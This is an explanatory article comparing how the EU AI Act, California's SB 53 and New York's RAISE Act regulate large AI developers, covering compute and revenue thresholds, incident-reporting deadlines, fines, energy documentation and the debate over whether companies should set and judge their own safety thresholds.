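The European Union, California and New York all regulate the largest AI developers, and identify them partly by their resources. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless its developer can show otherwise. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. These thresholds determine which developers have duties, but don't limit how much computation anyone may use or how much harm a model may do.

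| Duty | Must the developer give a number? | Does the law set a limit? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: document the energy used for the model | Yes, known or estimated | No | Regulators, on request |
| EU: assess and reduce systemic risks | Measurable criteria, for companies that follow the Code of Practice | No, the company chooses its own | The EU's AI Office, and the public only in part |
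| California: publish a safety framework and follow it | No | No | The public |
| California: publish a report with each new frontier model | No | No | The public |
| New York: publish a safety framework and follow it | No | No | The public |

California, New York and the EU also require reports of serious incidents, and they set deadlines. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm.

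The Code, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to the Act. Regulators assume that a company following it complies with the law. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, Meta has not, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. A signatory has to write down in advance how much risk it will accept, in measurable terms based on what the model can do, and keep a model off the market until every risk is within those limits. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to a release gate. The company still sets its own limits, but it can't easily change them after seeing the results.

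The main change in 2026 is enforcement. Since 2 August, under the EU AI Act's timetable, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, and $1 million would be 0.002% of that revenue.

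Much of the American laws' effect comes from holding companies to their own commitments. California can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework, which makes voluntary promises binding but also gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its internal practices, some of which go beyond the law.

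The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Although the bill didn't define "unreasonable" with a number, it would have let a court, and not only the developer, decide whether a release was acceptable. The legislature and the governor later agreed on a version that dropped the ban and moved closer to California's approach.

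Only the EU asks about energy. The documentation form in the Code of Practice wants the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, with the method of calculation. For inference it asks how much computation the model needs for a stated task, not how much energy a request uses. If a developer doesn't know the training energy, it may estimate it from the computing resources. Suppose the chips perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second at 1,400 watts each. A training run of 10²⁵ operations then takes 10¹⁰ chip-seconds and

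10¹⁰ s × 1,400 W = 1.4 × 10¹³ joules ≈ 3,900 MWh

That covers only the chips, so two developers who draw the measurement boundary differently could report very different figures for similar runs. The public won't see the figures unless the developer publishes them. A company could use ten times as much energy as its competitors and still comply fully if it recorded the amount.

### Who should set the threshold

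The most common criticism of these arrangements is that the companies set their own thresholds and judge whether they have met them. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for holding the model back but argues that the decision should never have been OpenAI's. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and users promised to switch to Anthropic as soon as they heard of the delay. Competitors that are further behind have even more to gain from ignoring a safety problem.

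Some evidence suggests that this pressure affects judgement. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its 2025 framework just after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026, as both companies prepared to sell shares to the public, OpenAI paused some of its work while Anthropic insisted that its own measures were strong enough to continue. Anthropic's safeguards may have been better, but investors and customers had to rely on the company's own claims.

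The companies can point to decisions that went against their interests. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 the day before its own conference, which a company led purely by sales would be unlikely to do, and says its training pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage. These cases show that safety evidence sometimes outweighs commercial interests, but not how often it fails to, because a company has little reason to announce that it released a model it had doubts about. The GPT-4o account is a rare exception, and OpenAI wrote it only after the public had noticed.

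A better argument for leaving thresholds to developers is that they know their models best and can change a test within days. A legislature that had fixed a list of safeguards for Critical models in 2025 would probably have chosen the wrong ones, because even OpenAI couldn't specify them yet. These are reasons to let companies design the tests, but not to let them grade the results as well.

Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI replied that government frameworks have a necessary role in setting broad standards, according to Asianet Newsable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also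 wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, a limit on speed that no current law imposes.

OpenAI's leaders answered within hours with a plan for shared standards. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model passed a set level of capability, so that the more careful ones wouldn't lose out. The plan doesn't specify who would enforce this. It would measure capability partly by perplexity. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so nobody outside can check them.

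The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public launch, but it has no power to block a release, and it published its results on 28 September, weeks after the launch. Outside testing can also create risks. ITPro traces misconfigurations behind incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for them. An independent tester therefore needs secure facilities. To decide whether a model can be released, it would also need enough time to run thousands of trials before launch, and a threshold that the developer can't change afterwards.
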